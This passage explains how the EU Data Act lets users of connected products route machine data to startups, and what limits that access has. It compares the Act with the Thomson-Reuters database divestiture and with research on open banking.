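The EU Data Act is more relevant to most application startups. Since September 12, 2025, it has let the owner or user of a connected product, such as a tractor or a factory pump, have the product's readings sent to another company. A startup that predicts breakdowns can therefore ask a factory to request its pump data, even if the manufacturer would prefer to sell those predictions itself. From September 2026, manufacturers must also design new products so that users can easily access the data.

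Under the Act, the startup can use the readings to offer a competing maintenance service but not to build a competing pump. The manufacturer must hand over the readings but not the conclusions it has drawn from them, and it can sometimes refuse in order to protect trade secrets. The smallest manufacturers are exempt from most of these duties. The largest digital companies, which the EU calls gatekeepers and which include Google and Amazon, can't receive data through this right because the law is meant to help smaller firms.

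A startup gains access to data one customer at a time. If a manufacturer has sold pumps to 1,000 factories and 30 of them hire the startup, the startup gets data from 30 factories while the manufacturer may still have data from all 1,000. The startup can't use the right of access to build an exclusive dataset either, because any of those 30 factories can send the same readings to a competitor. The Act therefore weakens manufacturers' control over data without transferring that control to anyone else. It is too recent for good evidence on whether it helps startups enter the market, and the Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 that would give manufacturers more grounds to refuse to share data.

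Older cases show that compulsory access can work when the recipient has a use for the data. When Thomson bought Reuters in 2008, American and European authorities made the companies sell copies of several financial databases, though they could keep the originals. FactSet, an established competitor, bought a copy of a database of company accounts and has maintained its own version since. But FactSet already had customers and analysts, and a startup with neither might have let the copy go out of date.

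The closest evidence about startups comes from open banking rules, which let customers send their bank records to other companies, much as the Data Act does for machine readings. Tania Babina and colleagues compared countries and found that venture investment in financial startups rose after governments adopted the rules. In Britain, small businesses that shared their records formed new relationships with lenders. But governments were more likely to adopt the rules where people already trusted financial startups, so the rules may not explain all of the increase in investment.
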